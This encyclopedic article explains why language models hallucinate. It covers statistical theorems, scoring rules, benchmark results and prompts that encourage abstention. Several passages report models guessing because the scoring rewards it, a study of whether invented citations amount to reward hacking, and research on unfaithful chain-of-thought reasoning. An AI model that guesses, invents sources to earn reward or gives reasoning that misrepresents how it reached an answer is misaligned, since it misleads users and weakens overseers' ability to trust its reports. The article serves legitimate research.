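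### Facts that appear once in training

Nothing else in the training text helps a model predict what the article calls arbitrary facts, such as birthdays. For these facts, the theorem shows that the minimum error rate depends on the singleton rate, which is the share of training statements that answer a question answered nowhere else in the training text.

Imagine a training set of ten statements about birthdays. Five give Ana's, three give Ben's, one gives Carla's and one gives Dev's. Carla and Dev are singletons, so the singleton rate is 2 in 10, or 20%. (The rate is a share of statements. Half of the people are singletons.)

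A model with a perfect memory would get all four birthdays right, including Carla's and Dev's. Its errors would come from people who do not appear in the ten statements. The singleton rate estimates how often such people will come up. The estimate is based on Alan Turing's idea that if 20% of the statements in a sample are about people mentioned only once, the chance that the next statement is about someone new is also about 20%.

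When a person is new to the model, the training text contains no information about their birthday. The proof can therefore treat the birthday as if it were picked at random after training, so the model cannot tell the right date from the wrong ones. But a calibrated model has learned how often text of this kind gives a date instead of abstaining, and it gives dates for unfamiliar people at about the same rate. Nearly all of these dates are wrong. So if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in training, a calibrated base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

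The full statement has some corrections. For $N$ training examples, with at least 99% probability,

$$\mathrm{err} \;\ge\; \mathrm{sr} - \frac{2}{\min_c |E_c|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

where $\mathrm{sr}$ is the singleton rate and $|E_c|$ is the number of wrong answers to question $c$, which is 364 for a birthday. The corrections can be large. With a singleton rate of 20% and a million training examples, the guaranteed error rate is only about 8%, even if $\delta$ is zero. With 100 million examples it is about 18%.

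In the supplement to the article, Kalai and colleagues also prove that a calibrated model need not do much worse than this. Their example is a model that memorises every answer it has seen. On other questions, it abstains as often as the training text does and otherwise picks an answer at random. Its error rate is almost exactly the singleton rate.

The bound is uninformative for facts that appear many times, such as the capitals of countries. If no fact is a singleton, its right-hand side is negative.

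### Yes-or-no questions

Theorem 1 gives no useful guarantee for a yes-or-no question, because there is one valid answer and one wrong one. The term $|V|/|E|$ is then 1, which cancels everything else. Kalai and colleagues prove a separate bound for multiple-choice questions with exactly one right option and no option to abstain:

$$\mathrm{err} \;\ge\; 2\left(1 - \frac{1}{C}\right)\mathrm{opt}(\mathcal{G})$$

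Here $C$ is the number of options, and $\mathrm{opt}(\mathcal{G})$ is the lowest error rate that any model of the given type could achieve on the Is-It-Valid test with the best cut-off. There is no calibration term because a model that must choose an option cannot avoid errors by abstaining.

The factor in front is 1.5 with four options and 1 with two, so on yes-or-no questions a model answers wrongly at least as often as the best model of its type mislabels answers. The supplement proves the same inequality for a single model at some cut-off. If the model's probabilities contain no information about which option is right, the model mislabels half of the test items, and the bound becomes $1 - 1/C$, which is the error rate of random guessing (75% with four options and 50% with two).

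The article's example is a trigram model, an old type that predicts each word from only the two before it. The model must complete "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of" with either "her mind" or "his mind". Both prompts end in "out of", so the model cannot distinguish them, and its accuracy cannot exceed 50%.

### What a guess is worth

Developers train base models further, partly to reduce errors, and the theorems do not rule out success. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual way of scoring models makes errors harder to reduce.

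Under plain accuracy, a correct answer earns one point, while a wrong answer and an abstention both earn nothing, so guessing cannot lower a score. Even a random guess at a birthday has an expected score of 1/365, compared with zero for abstaining. The article reviews ten influential benchmarks and finds that nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, may give a little credit, but possibly less than it gives a fair answer that contains factual errors.

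An error penalty changes the calculation. Suppose a wrong answer costs $L$ points, and the model has a probability $q$ of being right. The expected score of answering is

$$q - (1 - q)L$$

and abstaining scores 0. Answering is worthwhile if $q > (1-q)L$, which rearranges to $q(1+L) > L$. The model should therefore answer only if its probability of being right is above the threshold

$$t = \frac{L}{1+L}$$

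If a model is 30% sure of a founding year and a wrong answer loses 3 points, its expected score for answering is 0.3 − 0.7 × 3, or −1.8. The table also covers a model that picks yes or no at random.

| Error penalty | Threshold for answering | Expected score when 30% sure | Expected score of a blind yes-or-no guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 50% | −0.4 | 0 |
| 3 | 75% | −1.8 | −1 |

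A penalty of 1 point for a wrong answer, as in the net score, is enough to discourage the 30% guess. But at that penalty, a blind yes-or-no guess scores the same on average as "I don't know". In general, a blind guess among $C$ options breaks even at a penalty of $1/(C-1)$, which is 1/364 of a point for a birthday. A rule that strongly discourages invented dates may therefore do nothing to discourage guesses at yes-or-no questions.

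Offering credit for abstention has the same effect as penalising errors. If "I don't know" earns 0.75 points and a wrong answer earns nothing, a model should answer only when its confidence exceeds 75%, the same threshold as with a penalty of 3 points for errors. (The preprint mistakenly gives this penalty as 2.) Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule in each question, since a model cannot adapt to an unstated penalty, and they test this with SimpleQA.

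This arithmetic shows what a model that maximised its score would do. Scores affect real models less directly, through developers' choices of data, training methods and release versions. On SimpleQA, OpenAI's o4-mini has slightly higher plain accuracy than GPT-5-mini but makes far more errors, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would prefer o4-mini.

### Errors from limited memory

According to Kalai and colleagues, a model with no information about a fact could in principle detect this and abstain. Guo and Li study a case where abstaining should be even easier. They assume a closed world, in which every true fact appears in the training data and everything else counts as false. A model that could store the whole list of facts would make no mistakes, so they study what happens when a model cannot.

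One theory treats the model as a membership tester, a system that receives a claim and gives a score between 0 and 1 for how likely the claim is to be on the list of facts. A simple version is the Bloom filter, which programmers use to check quickly whether an item is on a long list. A Bloom filter saves memory by storing a kind of fingerprint of the list. It never misses an item on the list, but it sometimes accepts one that is not, because the fingerprints happen to match.

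Let $\mu_K$ be the distribution of scores that the tester gives to facts, and $\mu_N$ the distribution for false claims. Guo and Li prove that when facts are a tiny share of all plausible claims, the least memory that can produce these scores, in bits per fact, is

$$\mathrm{KL}(\mu_K \,\|\, \mu_N) = \sum_x \mu_K(x)\log_2\frac{\mu_K(x)}{\mu_N(x)}$$

This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero if facts and false claims receive the same scores and grows as the scores become easier to tell apart. The result is a rate-distortion theorem, which gives the smallest amount of memory that keeps errors below a chosen level.

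The next step is to find the scores that need the least memory. The penalty for a score $x$ is $-\ln x$ if the claim is a fact and $-\ln(1-x)$ if it is false, the same kind of penalty as in pretraining. If the average penalties may be at most $\varepsilon_K$ for facts and $\varepsilon_N$ for false claims, there is only one best solution (unless the limits are so loose that no memory is needed). Every fact gets the same high score, $x^* = e^{-\varepsilon_K}$. Most false claims get a score of 0, but a fraction

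$$q^* = \frac{\varepsilon_N}{-\ln(1-x^*)}$$

of them get $x^*$ as well.

A model with too little memory gains nothing by giving doubtful claims a middling score. If only false claims received a particular middling score, the model could change that score to 0 without using more memory and avoid the penalty. The only errors left are false claims that receive the same score as facts. Raising the cut-off for accepting a claim does not help, because a cut-off that excludes these false claims also excludes every fact.

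With this solution, the model needs $\log_2(1/q^*)$ bits of memory per fact, so each extra bit halves the share of false claims it accepts. At 5 bits per fact, it accepts one false claim in 32. If the claims are birthdays, with 364 false dates for each person, about 11 false dates per person would score as highly as the true one. At 10 bits, there would be about one such date for every three people. Guo and Li also consider models that are allowed to forget some facts. Forgetting saves memory, but when the universe of claims is very large, a model with finite memory per fact cannot reduce its rate of false acceptances to zero unless it rejects every claim.

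Experiments with small models came close to these predictions. Guo and Li trained tiny transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, to recognise 15,145 random strings of 15 letters. Most false strings scored near 0, but some scored as high as the real ones. In a model with one parameter per string, the scores needed about 12% more memory than the theoretical minimum. Training that put more weight on recognising real strings also made the model accept more false ones. They then fine-tuned a larger model, Qwen3.5-2B, on 10,000 random ID numbers or real ISBNs, the numbers that identify books. It used 14% to 22% more memory than the minimum, with no clear advantage for real ISBNs.

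Guo and Li argue that even models with billions of parameters may lack room for rare facts such as birthdays, because grammar, reasoning and common knowledge reduce the training penalty more and so take up capacity first. They add that standard training methods discourage pure memorisation. They cite an experiment by Pan and colleagues on 400,000 invented profiles, in which a model with about 253 million parameters reached only about 40% accuracy on people who appeared four times in training, so its errors were not limited to singletons.

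The two theories have different implications for detecting errors. The ideal guesser described by Kalai and colleagues spreads its probability over many dates, so its uncertainty can be detected. In the memory account, the model gives the false claim the same score as a true one, so the mistake can't be detected from the score.

### Experiments on the singleton rate

In the main empirical follow-up, *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025), Miao and Kearns found that errors rise with the singleton rate, the share of facts that appear only once in the training data, but not one-to-one. They trained bigram models, which predict each item from the one before it, on 10,000 statements about films and varied how often each fact was repeated. As the singleton rate rose from 0% to 100%, the share of false statements rose roughly linearly from about 0% to about 50%.

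That is half the singleton rate. This is consistent with the bound, which subtracts miscalibration, because miscalibration rose along with the singleton rate. An imperfectly calibrated model can therefore have an error rate below 20% even when the singleton rate is 20%.

Miao and Kearns also fine-tuned four small language models on invented biographies, and again found fewer false statements when fewer facts were singletons. They then deliberately miscalibrated the models by repeating some training examples many times. In T5-Small, repeating 5% of the examples ten times near the end of training cut false statements by about 40%, without making the model worse at recalling facts on request. The theory predicts that miscalibration makes such a reduction possible. In two GPT-2 models, however, late repetition increased false statements, while early repetition reduced them by 8% to 10%.

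All of these models are tiny by current standards, and the biographies are artificial. The paper appeared in *PNAS* in February 2026 and lists its reviewers as "A.K." of OpenAI and "S.S.V." of Georgia Tech, evidently Kalai and Vempala, so it is not a fully independent check on their theory. It also does not measure the singleton rate of any commercial model's training data, and the 20% in the birthday example is only an illustration.

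### Invented references and the role of incentives

Models are notorious for inventing book and article references, which is a difficult case for the singleton theory. Authors, publishers and libraries repeat real references in many places, so few should be singletons. Kalai and Vempala (2024) concluded in an earlier version of the theory, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, that there was "no statistical reason" for pretraining to cause errors about them.

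Kalai and colleagues respond that the singleton rate sets only a minimum error rate, and that a model can also err because it is poorly suited to the task. A neural network, for example, stores titles less reliably than a database does. This explanation is reasonable, but it does not predict how many errors there should be. The memory account explains these errors better, since a reference is a long string of details that are hard to guess, and a model may fail to store it even after seeing it several times.

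Incentives may also contribute. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, points out that Kalai and colleagues name both missing knowledge and rewards for guessing as causes, but do not separate them empirically. To try to separate the two, Naboulsi put 900 questions about law, science and medicine to twelve open models at different stages of training. The questions called for well-known works, obscure but real works, or works that do not exist.

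The rate of invented citations rose from 4.8% to 56.7% with training after the base stage. Asking for citations increased the rate sharply in the tuned models but not in the three original base models. Asking for a longer answer did not have as large an effect.

But the study's main test did not support the incentive theory. If training had taught models to invent sources for reward, Naboulsi expected the increase to be largest where the incentive to invent them was strongest, but it was not. Tuned models may also invent citations just because they are better at following an instruction to provide some. Naboulsi concludes that rewards may play a causal role, but that proving it would require changing the rewards during training.

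Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, reject the incentive explanation. They argue that a transformer can only continue patterns in text, and that its probabilities reflect how common a pattern is, not whether the model knows something. In their view, better scoring could teach a model to write "I don't know", but the model would have no basis for deciding when to write it. As evidence, they report that their own system prevented all false answers by checking a model's claims against an external store of facts and forcing the model to abstain when a claim fails the check.

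The success of an external check does not rule out other methods, and there is evidence that models have some basis for abstaining. In the *Nature* article's figures, GPT-5-mini was right on about 43% of the SimpleQA questions it chose to answer. When told to make its best guess, it answered nearly all the questions but was right on only about 9% of the additional ones, so it had mostly abstained where it would have been wrong. The criticism also does not address half of the theory, since the theorems about pretraining do not involve incentives or assume a transformer.

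### Real facts and contradictory answers

Both theories simplify by treating each fact as random and unrelated to the others, but the founding year of a town is not random. A model that has learned when settlers reached the region can narrow the year down to a few decades, and may do much better than chance on a town it has never seen. Other simplifications probably make the predicted error rates too low. Real training text contains mistakes, which models can repeat, and it states the same fact in many ways. Obscure people may also make up a larger share of users' questions than of the training text.

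The assumption that facts are unrelated matters most for inconsistent answers. The theory of Kalai and colleagues fits one kind of inconsistency. A model that spreads its probability over 365 dates will give different dates on different attempts, much as DeepSeek-V3 did when asked for Kalai's birthday. But neither theory includes logical connections between questions. In the memory account, a model scores each claim separately, so it could accept both "Settlers founded the town before 1850" and "Settlers founded the town in 1850 or later". The account doesn't predict how often this would happen, or whether the model would be more likely to accept both claims than to reject both.

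The multiple-choice bound cannot settle this either, because it concerns only the average error rate. Suppose a model has no information about the town and answers yes to both questions. One answer is wrong, so its error rate is 50%. Another model answers consistently, saying yes to one question at random and no to the other. Its answers are both right half the time and both wrong the other half, so its average error rate is also 50%. With an error penalty of 1, both models have an expected score of zero.

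## Benchmark results and the effect of the scoring rule

After a grader labels a model's answers, researchers convert the labels into a score. Benchmarks use different scoring formulas, and the choice of formula can reverse the ranking of two models.

### Five scores from the same 100 answers

Suppose a model receives $N$ questions. It gives $c$ correct, $p$ partially correct and $i$ incorrect answers, and abstains $a$ times. (SimpleQA's grader has no "partially correct" label, so $p$ is zero there.) Researchers commonly report five scores:

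- Accuracy is $c/N$.
- Correct-given-attempted leaves out the abstentions. On SimpleQA it is $c/(c+i)$.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of accuracy and correct-given-attempted, which works out at $2c/(N+c+i)$. Google uses it to rank models on SimpleQA Verified.
- The net score is $100(c-i)/N$. Jackson and colleagues, who use it for AA-Omniscience, call it the Omniscience Index.
- The hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience is $i/(p+i+a)$, or incorrect answers as a share of all questions that the model did not answer correctly.

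The first column of the table gives the scores of a hypothetical model that answers 70 of 100 questions, 40 correctly and 30 incorrectly, and abstains on the other 30. In the second column, the same model also guesses at those 30 questions and gets 3 of them right. The third column is for a different model that answers only 10 questions, all correctly, and abstains on the other 90.

| Score | 40 right, 30 wrong, 30 abstentions | 43 right, 57 wrong | 10 right, 90 abstentions |
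|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 40% | 43% | 10% |
| Correct-given-attempted | 57% | 43% | 100% |
| F1 | 47% | 43% | 18% |
| Net score | 10 | −14 | 10 |
| Hallucination rate | 50% | 100% | 0% |

Guessing raises the model's accuracy by three points and worsens all its other scores. The cautious model ranks first on correct-given-attempted, although it leaves nine questions in ten unanswered. It has the same net score (right answers minus wrong ones) as the original model, because the original gets 40 right and 30 wrong, while the cautious model gets 10 right and none wrong.

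F1 discourages only guesses that are unlikely to be right. An extra guess with probability $q$ of being right adds $2q$ to the numerator on average and 1 to the denominator, so it raises F1 whenever $q$ is more than half the current F1. The model in the first column should therefore guess whenever it is at least 24% sure. Because F1 cannot exceed 100%, this threshold never rises above 50%, which is the threshold for every model under the net score.

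On SimpleQA, o4-mini is more accurate than GPT-5-mini but scores lower under other formulas. In tests by Kalai and colleagues, o4-mini answered 20.6% of the questions correctly and 76.8% incorrectly, while GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% incorrectly. GPT-5-mini therefore has a higher F1 (23% against 21%) and a much higher net score, which is the percentage correct minus the percentage incorrect (−5 against −56). When the researchers told both models that abstaining would earn nothing, GPT-5-mini was also more accurate, at 21.8% against 20.2%.

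### Why a 70% hallucination rate can mean 22% wrong answers

AA-Omniscience's hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not get right, though readers easily mistake it for the share of all answers that are false. Claude Fable 5.1 has an accuracy of 68% and a net score of 46 on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current version of the benchmark. The net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, so the model must have been wrong on about 22% of the questions and abstained or been partially correct on about 10%. Dividing the 22% it got wrong by the 32% it did not get right gives a hallucination rate of about 70%.

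The hallucination rate describes what a model does when it lacks the right answer. As a model learns more, fewer questions remain in the denominator, and they are the hardest ones. A model that got 95 questions right, got 4 wrong and abstained once would have a rate of 80%, or 4 of the 5 it did not get right.

Two models can therefore have very different hallucination rates and give the same number of wrong answers. On the first version of the benchmark, Claude Haiku 4.5 had an accuracy of 16% and a hallucination rate of 26%, so it was wrong on about 22% of all questions. Claude Fable 5 was also wrong on about 22%, but its accuracy was 65.4%, and its hallucination rate was 63.6% according to Artificial Analysis (2026). Few users would prefer Haiku for such questions. Artificial Analysis found the lowest hallucination rate in August 2026, 1%, in MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model, but a rate that low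 doesn't show how many questions the model answers correctly.

### How AA-Omniscience tests models

AA-Omniscience covers 42 topics in six domains: business; humanities and social sciences; health; law; software engineering; and science, engineering and mathematics. Jackson and colleagues chose them because people in these fields use language models and need exact facts. They wanted to avoid trivia, so the questions cover subjects such as court cases and software versions, whereas those in SimpleQA cover awards, politicians and television.

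A program built on GPT-5 wrote the questions from textbooks, official documentation and similar sources, then revised or discarded unclear ones. For example, many cases fit the question "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?", so the program changed it to ask for a Privy Council case decided in 2020. The team also tested the questions on leading models to keep the set hard, as with SimpleQA.

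The models get no documents or tools. They are told to give only the answer, and that saying they do not know is better than getting it wrong. The instructions do not give the size of the penalty. Taken literally, they imply that a model should sometimes abstain, but not that the break-even point is 50%.

In November 2025, only three of the 36 models tested gave more right answers than wrong ones. Claude Opus 4.1 came first with a net score of 4.8, ahead of GPT-5.1 and Grok 4. A model that refused every question would have scored 0 and come fourth.

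| Model, November 2025 | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers, as a share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 36% | 48% | 31% |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | 39% |
| GPT-5 (high reasoning effort) | 39% | 81% | 49% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 16% | 26% | 22% |

GPT-5 scored the same as Grok 4 on this measure but guessed far more often. Although Haiku had the lowest hallucination rate of any model, it gave more wrong answers than right ones. Among models whose size is public, larger ones were more accurate but did not reliably have lower hallucination rates.

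Scores rose quickly after that. On the same version of the test, Claude Fable 5 reached 43 by August 2026, mostly by answering more questions correctly. Some newer models also guess more. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5*, Opus 5 gained 7 points over Opus 4.8 even though its hallucination rate rose by 14 points, to 50%. Fable 5.1 had higher accuracy (67.2%) and a higher hallucination rate (72.6%) than Fable 5, and the two changes cancelled out in the net score.

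### The newest results

Artificial Analysis replaced the test with version 1.1 in October 2026. According to its methodology, the new version has 3,000 questions instead of 6,000. The company removed the 600 questions it had published and those that no longer separated good models from bad ones. It also added new questions, corrected faulty ones and changed the grader model. Most models score lower on v1.1 because the questions are harder, so the difference between 43 on v1 and 46 on v1.1 does not show a three-point gain.

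As of 1 November 2026, the highest net scores on v1.1 were 54 for Gemini 4 Carbon, 48 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 46 for Claude Fable 5.1. Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68%. The lowest hallucination rates were 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 14% for Command A+. Neither Claude Fable 5.2 nor GPT-6.2 Astra is among these leading results.

If Carbon's net score is 54 and its hallucination rate is 11%, it was right on about 59% of the questions and wrong on about 5%. Fable 5.1 was right on 68% and wrong on 22%. Of the questions each model answered, Carbon got about 7% wrong and Fable 5.1 about 24%. Fable is the better model for someone who will check every answer anyway. Carbon is the better choice if a wrong answer does more than about half as much harm as a right answer does good. Argon's 4% hallucination rate is less impressive than it looks, because a model with that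 rate and a net score below the top three must have answered fewer than half the questions correctly.

When Anthropic's safety filters flag a request, Anthropic sends it to a different Claude model, and Artificial Analysis leaves this feature on when it tests Claude models. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that this happened in about 8% of tasks across all its benchmarks when it tested Fable 5 in June, mostly on scientific questions, including some from AA-Omniscience. Fable 5's AA-Omniscience score therefore reflects the answers a customer gets from the service and is an imperfect measure of what Fable 5 itself knows.

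### Differences between domains

No model led in every domain in November 2025, so the overall winner isn't necessarily the best model for, say, legal questions. Claude Opus 4.1 had the best net score in law, software engineering, and the humanities and social sciences; GPT-5.1 had the best in business; and Grok 4 had the best in health and in science, engineering and mathematics. Weaker models could also rank higher in a particular domain than they did overall. Grok 4 Fast came sixteenth overall but seventh in science, engineering and mathematics.

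These results do not show which domains are hardest for models. Jackson and colleagues scale the scores within each domain so that the best model there appears in green and the worst in red. A model's law score can appear in green even if the model is wrong about many cases. Even raw scores would partly reflect how hard the question writers made the questions in each domain.

The evidence is also weaker for narrow topics than for whole domains. With 3,000 questions on 42 topics, v1.1 averages about 70 per topic. If a model gets half of 70 questions right, the margin of error on its accuracy is about 12 percentage points, so most differences between good models on a single topic could be due to chance. Jackson and colleagues warn against using the 600 questions they published from v1 to compare models by domain or topic.

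### Asking for a guess

The research group Epoch AI gives models the opposite instruction when it runs SimpleQA Verified. It tells them the task is a guessing game with no penalty for errors and asks for a single best guess. Epoch reports plain accuracy instead of Google's F1.

Epoch adopted this prompt on 27 August 2026, on the advice of Generality Labs, after testing nine wordings and the bare question on 12 models. The models differed widely in how often they declined to answer. Given only the question, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 82% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.5 64%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro 2%. Haiku's accuracy therefore could not exceed 18%, even if every answer it gave was correct. Among the models Epoch retested, the new prompt cut the average share of questions declined from 15% to under 1%. Epoch discarded the earlier scores because they depended on how often a model declined as well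 as on its factual knowledge.

Epoch's prompt measures how many questions a model can answer when it isn't given the choice to abstain. Without that choice, the test can't show whether the model can tell its good answers from its bad ones. AA-Omniscience's prompt tests both knowledge and the choice of whether to answer. A model that guesses at everything could do well on Epoch's test and badly on AA-Omniscience, so a user who wants to know whether to trust a flat statement needs a test like the latter. Epoch also suspects that Qwen3-Max-Instruct saw the SimpleQA Verified questions in training, which would inflate its score on either kind of test.

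Scores from models with web search belong in a separate table. Search can push accuracy on SimpleQA towards 100%, since every question has an answer on a web page. Such a score mostly measures how well a system finds and reads pages, so it is a poor guide to how accurately the same model will answer from memory.

### An experiment with stated and unstated rules

Kalai and colleagues tested whether the scoring rule affects developers' incentive to make a model more careful. In February 2026, they put all 4,326 SimpleQA questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, and compared each model's ordinary answers with its answers under a simple safeguard. With the safeguard, the model answers each question twice, independently, and then checks whether the two answers are consistent. If they are, the system gives the first answer. Otherwise, it replies "I don't know".

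In half of the conditions, the models received only the question. The researchers scored those answers twice, once with no penalty for errors and once with a penalty of 1 point. In the other half, they added the scoring rule to each question, stated as the credit the model would receive for abstaining, and scored the answers by that rule. Each cell below gives the average score for ordinary answers, followed by the score with the safeguard.

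| Model | Rule unstated, no penalty | Rule unstated, penalty of 1 | Rule stated, no penalty | Rule stated, penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

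The difference between the first two columns is the share of wrong answers. The safeguard reduced that share from 28% to 9% for Gemini 3 Pro, from 44% to 14% for GPT-5, from 47% to 15% for Grok 4, and from 30% to 20% for Opus 4.5. But it also lowered accuracy for all four models, by 3 to 13 points, so a developer who judged models by accuracy would reject it even though it removed two thirds of GPT-5's errors.

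When the prompt stated the scoring rule, the safeguard improved every score, including accuracy. Abstaining doesn't help when wrong answers carry no penalty, so for that condition the researchers replaced the safeguard with a procedure in which the model picks the better of its two answers. The result shows that a second answer is useful under either rule, provided the system is told which rule applies.

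Stating the scoring rule also improved scores when no safeguard was used. With a penalty of 1, stating the rule raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. Opus 4.5 gained most from being told that there was no penalty, which raised its accuracy from 37% to 46% because it had been withholding correct answers.

The models still did not abstain enough. The researchers also stated penalties of 3 and 9 points for wrong answers, which make it worth answering only above 75% and 90% confidence. The models mostly abstained more as the penalty rose, but without the safeguard all four had negative scores at both levels, worse than if they had answered "I don't know" to all 4,326 questions.

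The researchers used default settings and did not adjust for cost, so the table is not a fair ranking of the four companies' models. The safeguard requires two answers and a comparison for every question, and it misses errors that appear in both answers.

### Telling models the payoffs

Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) went further in *I-CALM*, using a prompt that combines three ways of encouraging abstention. They ask the model for a confidence figure with each answer and tell it that a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1 and "I don't know" earns 0.4. They also list five principles, such as telling the truth and not making assumptions without evidence. The payoffs appear only in the prompt and are not used to train the model.

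With these payoffs, a model should answer only if its probability $q$ of being right is above 0.7. In general, if a right answer earns $\alpha$, a wrong one loses $\beta$ and abstention earns $\gamma$, the threshold is

$$q > \frac{\beta + \gamma}{\alpha + \beta}$$

The team tested three models on PopQA, which has many questions about little-known subjects. After every abstention, they asked the model for its best guess to find out whether it had abstained on the right questions. Each cell gives the share of questions that the model answered, then the share of those answers that were wrong.

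| Model | Question only | Told to say "I don't know" if uncertain | I-CALM prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 97%, 53% wrong | 29%, 22% wrong | 56%, 36% wrong |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100%, 44% wrong | 70%, 33% wrong | 71%, 32% wrong |
| Llama 3 8B | 96%, 68% wrong | 0.2%, 12% wrong | 45%, 52% wrong |

With the I-CALM prompt, GPT-5 mini withheld 64% of the answers it would have got wrong and gave 81% of those it would have got right. The simpler instruction made it more accurate when it did answer, but it also withheld more than half of its correct answers. Llama answered almost nothing when given the same instruction, so an instruction that works well on one model can make another useless.

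A simpler method may provide most of this benefit. The team also asked models for confidence figures and kept only the most confident answers, matching the number that models gave under I-CALM. For GPT-5 mini, 32% of these answers were wrong, compared with 36% under I-CALM. The two methods did about equally well for Gemini, and I-CALM was clearly ahead only for Llama. However, in 14 of 15 combinations of models and question sets, the full prompt separated right answers from wrong ones better than payoffs and confidence figures alone. It hardly changed how many questions the models could get right when forced to answer, so the improvement came from better choices about when to answer.

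A test with extreme payoffs suggests that models do not calculate the expected score before answering. The team raised the penalty for an error from 1 point to 100, which raises the confidence needed to justify answering from 70% to over 99%. GPT-5 mini should then have answered almost nothing, but it withheld only 47% of its wrong answers, compared with 48% before. When the team set the reward for abstaining at 40 points, answering could never be the better choice, yet the model still gave 68% of the answers it would have got right. It reacted more strongly to that reward than to the penalty, which matches Zong and colleagues' general finding that telling a model about the reward for abstaining matters more than telling it about the penalty for errors.

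### Users who state no penalty

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge an obvious objection to their proposal, that people rarely tell a chatbot how sure it should be before it answers. Someone who types "When did settlers found the town?" has stated no rule, so the relevant results are in the unstated columns, where GPT-5 was wrong on 44% of SimpleQA questions. A model could learn to follow stated rules perfectly and still guess whenever nobody states one.

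The objection limits what a stated-rule score can tell a user, but it is a weaker argument against using such scores in development. A company can put a rule in the instructions that precede every conversation with its chatbot, and the I-CALM results suggest that this would reduce errors even though the model does not take the numbers literally. Users who state no rule are still subject to the company's default, and these defaults can differ widely. Haiku mostly declined to answer Epoch's bare questions, while Gemini almost always answered them.

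A harder problem is which penalty to choose. A wrong founding year matters little in a pub quiz and a good deal in a legal filing, and a fixed penalty of 1 suits neither especially well. Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *BAS*, avoid the choice by averaging over every possible threshold. The model states a confidence $s$ with its answer, and each imaginary user accepts the answer only if $s$ reaches that user's own threshold $t$. A wrong answer costs the user $t/(1-t)$ points. Averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1, a right answer earns $s$ and a wrong one earns

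$$s + \ln(1-s)$$

A wrong answer loses about 0.2 points when the model states 50% confidence, 1.4 points at 90%, and 3.6 points at 99%. A model that always reported zero confidence would score zero, since nobody would rely on it. All twelve models tested on SimpleQA, including GPT-4o, Grok-3 and DeepSeek-R1, scored below zero. The average gap between their stated confidence and actual accuracy was between 49 and 84 percentage points. But on multiple-choice medical questions, the larger models had positive scores and small gaps, so a model's stated confidence can be reliable in one setting and badly wrong in another.

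## Experiments with reversed yes-or-no questions

Reversed questions can expose an error even without a reference answer. For two hypothetical towns, Alder and Birch, a model that answers yes to both "Is Alder older than Birch?" and "Is Birch older than Alder?" must be wrong at least once.

In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2026; first version March 2025) put 4,834 pairs of this kind to 15 leading models and one base model, counting Claude 3.7 Sonnet three times, with different settings. They mainly wanted to find out whether a model's written reasoning shows how it really arrives at an answer, but the experiment also shows how often models contradict themselves about obscure facts.

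### How the researchers built the pairs

The questions compare films, books, songs, historical figures, news articles and places. One asks whether Bermudo II of León was born earlier than Bernardin Frankopan. ChatGPT-4o rated how well known each person, work or place was on a scale from 1 to 10, and the researchers kept only those rated 5 or lower. They took the correct values from web searches and required at least two sources for each. The two values in a comparison could not be very close or very far apart. Release dates, for example, had to differ by at least two years.

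Some questions have no clear opposite. If two towns are the same age, a model can correctly answer no both when asked whether the first is older and when asked whether the second is. The researchers therefore had a model check each question for ambiguity, then check whether giving the same answer to the question and its reverse would be a contradiction. They inspected samples by hand and improved this filter over five rounds. Error rates across models fell from 3.2–19.6% to 0.04–13.5%, so faulty questions had caused much of the apparent inconsistency.

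One of the researchers then labelled 400 pairs without seeing the filter's decisions. The filter caught 80% of the ambiguous questions in a new sample, and about 2% of the pairs it kept were still ambiguous. One pair it kept asks whether Mérida in Venezuela or Pavlohrad in Ukraine has the smaller area. English Wikipedia gives Mérida more than twice the area that Spanish Wikipedia does.

Each model answered each question ten times at a temperature of 0.7. The prompt was to think step by step and then answer yes or no. Claude 3.7 Sonnet labelled the replies "yes", "no" or "unknown".

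### Three conditions for flagging a pair

The researchers call a pair "unfaithful" if it meets three conditions:

- The model's accuracy on the two questions differs by at least 50 percentage points.
- Across all questions with the same topic and comparison, such as which of two books is longer, the share of yes answers is at least 5 points above or below 50%.
- The question with the lower accuracy has a correct answer that goes against this group-wide leaning.

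Suppose the town of Alder is older than the town of Birch. A model answers yes nine times out of ten to "Is Alder older than Birch?" and seven times out of ten to "Is Birch older than Alder?" Its accuracy is 90% on the first question and 30% on the second, a gap of 60 points. If every reply is a yes or a no, a gap of at least 50 points means that at least 15 of the 20 replies are the same, and here 16 are yes. Suppose also that the model answers yes to 58% of all questions about which of two towns is older. The Birch question has the lower accuracy, and its correct answer is no, which goes against the model's leaning toward yes, so the pair meets all three conditions.

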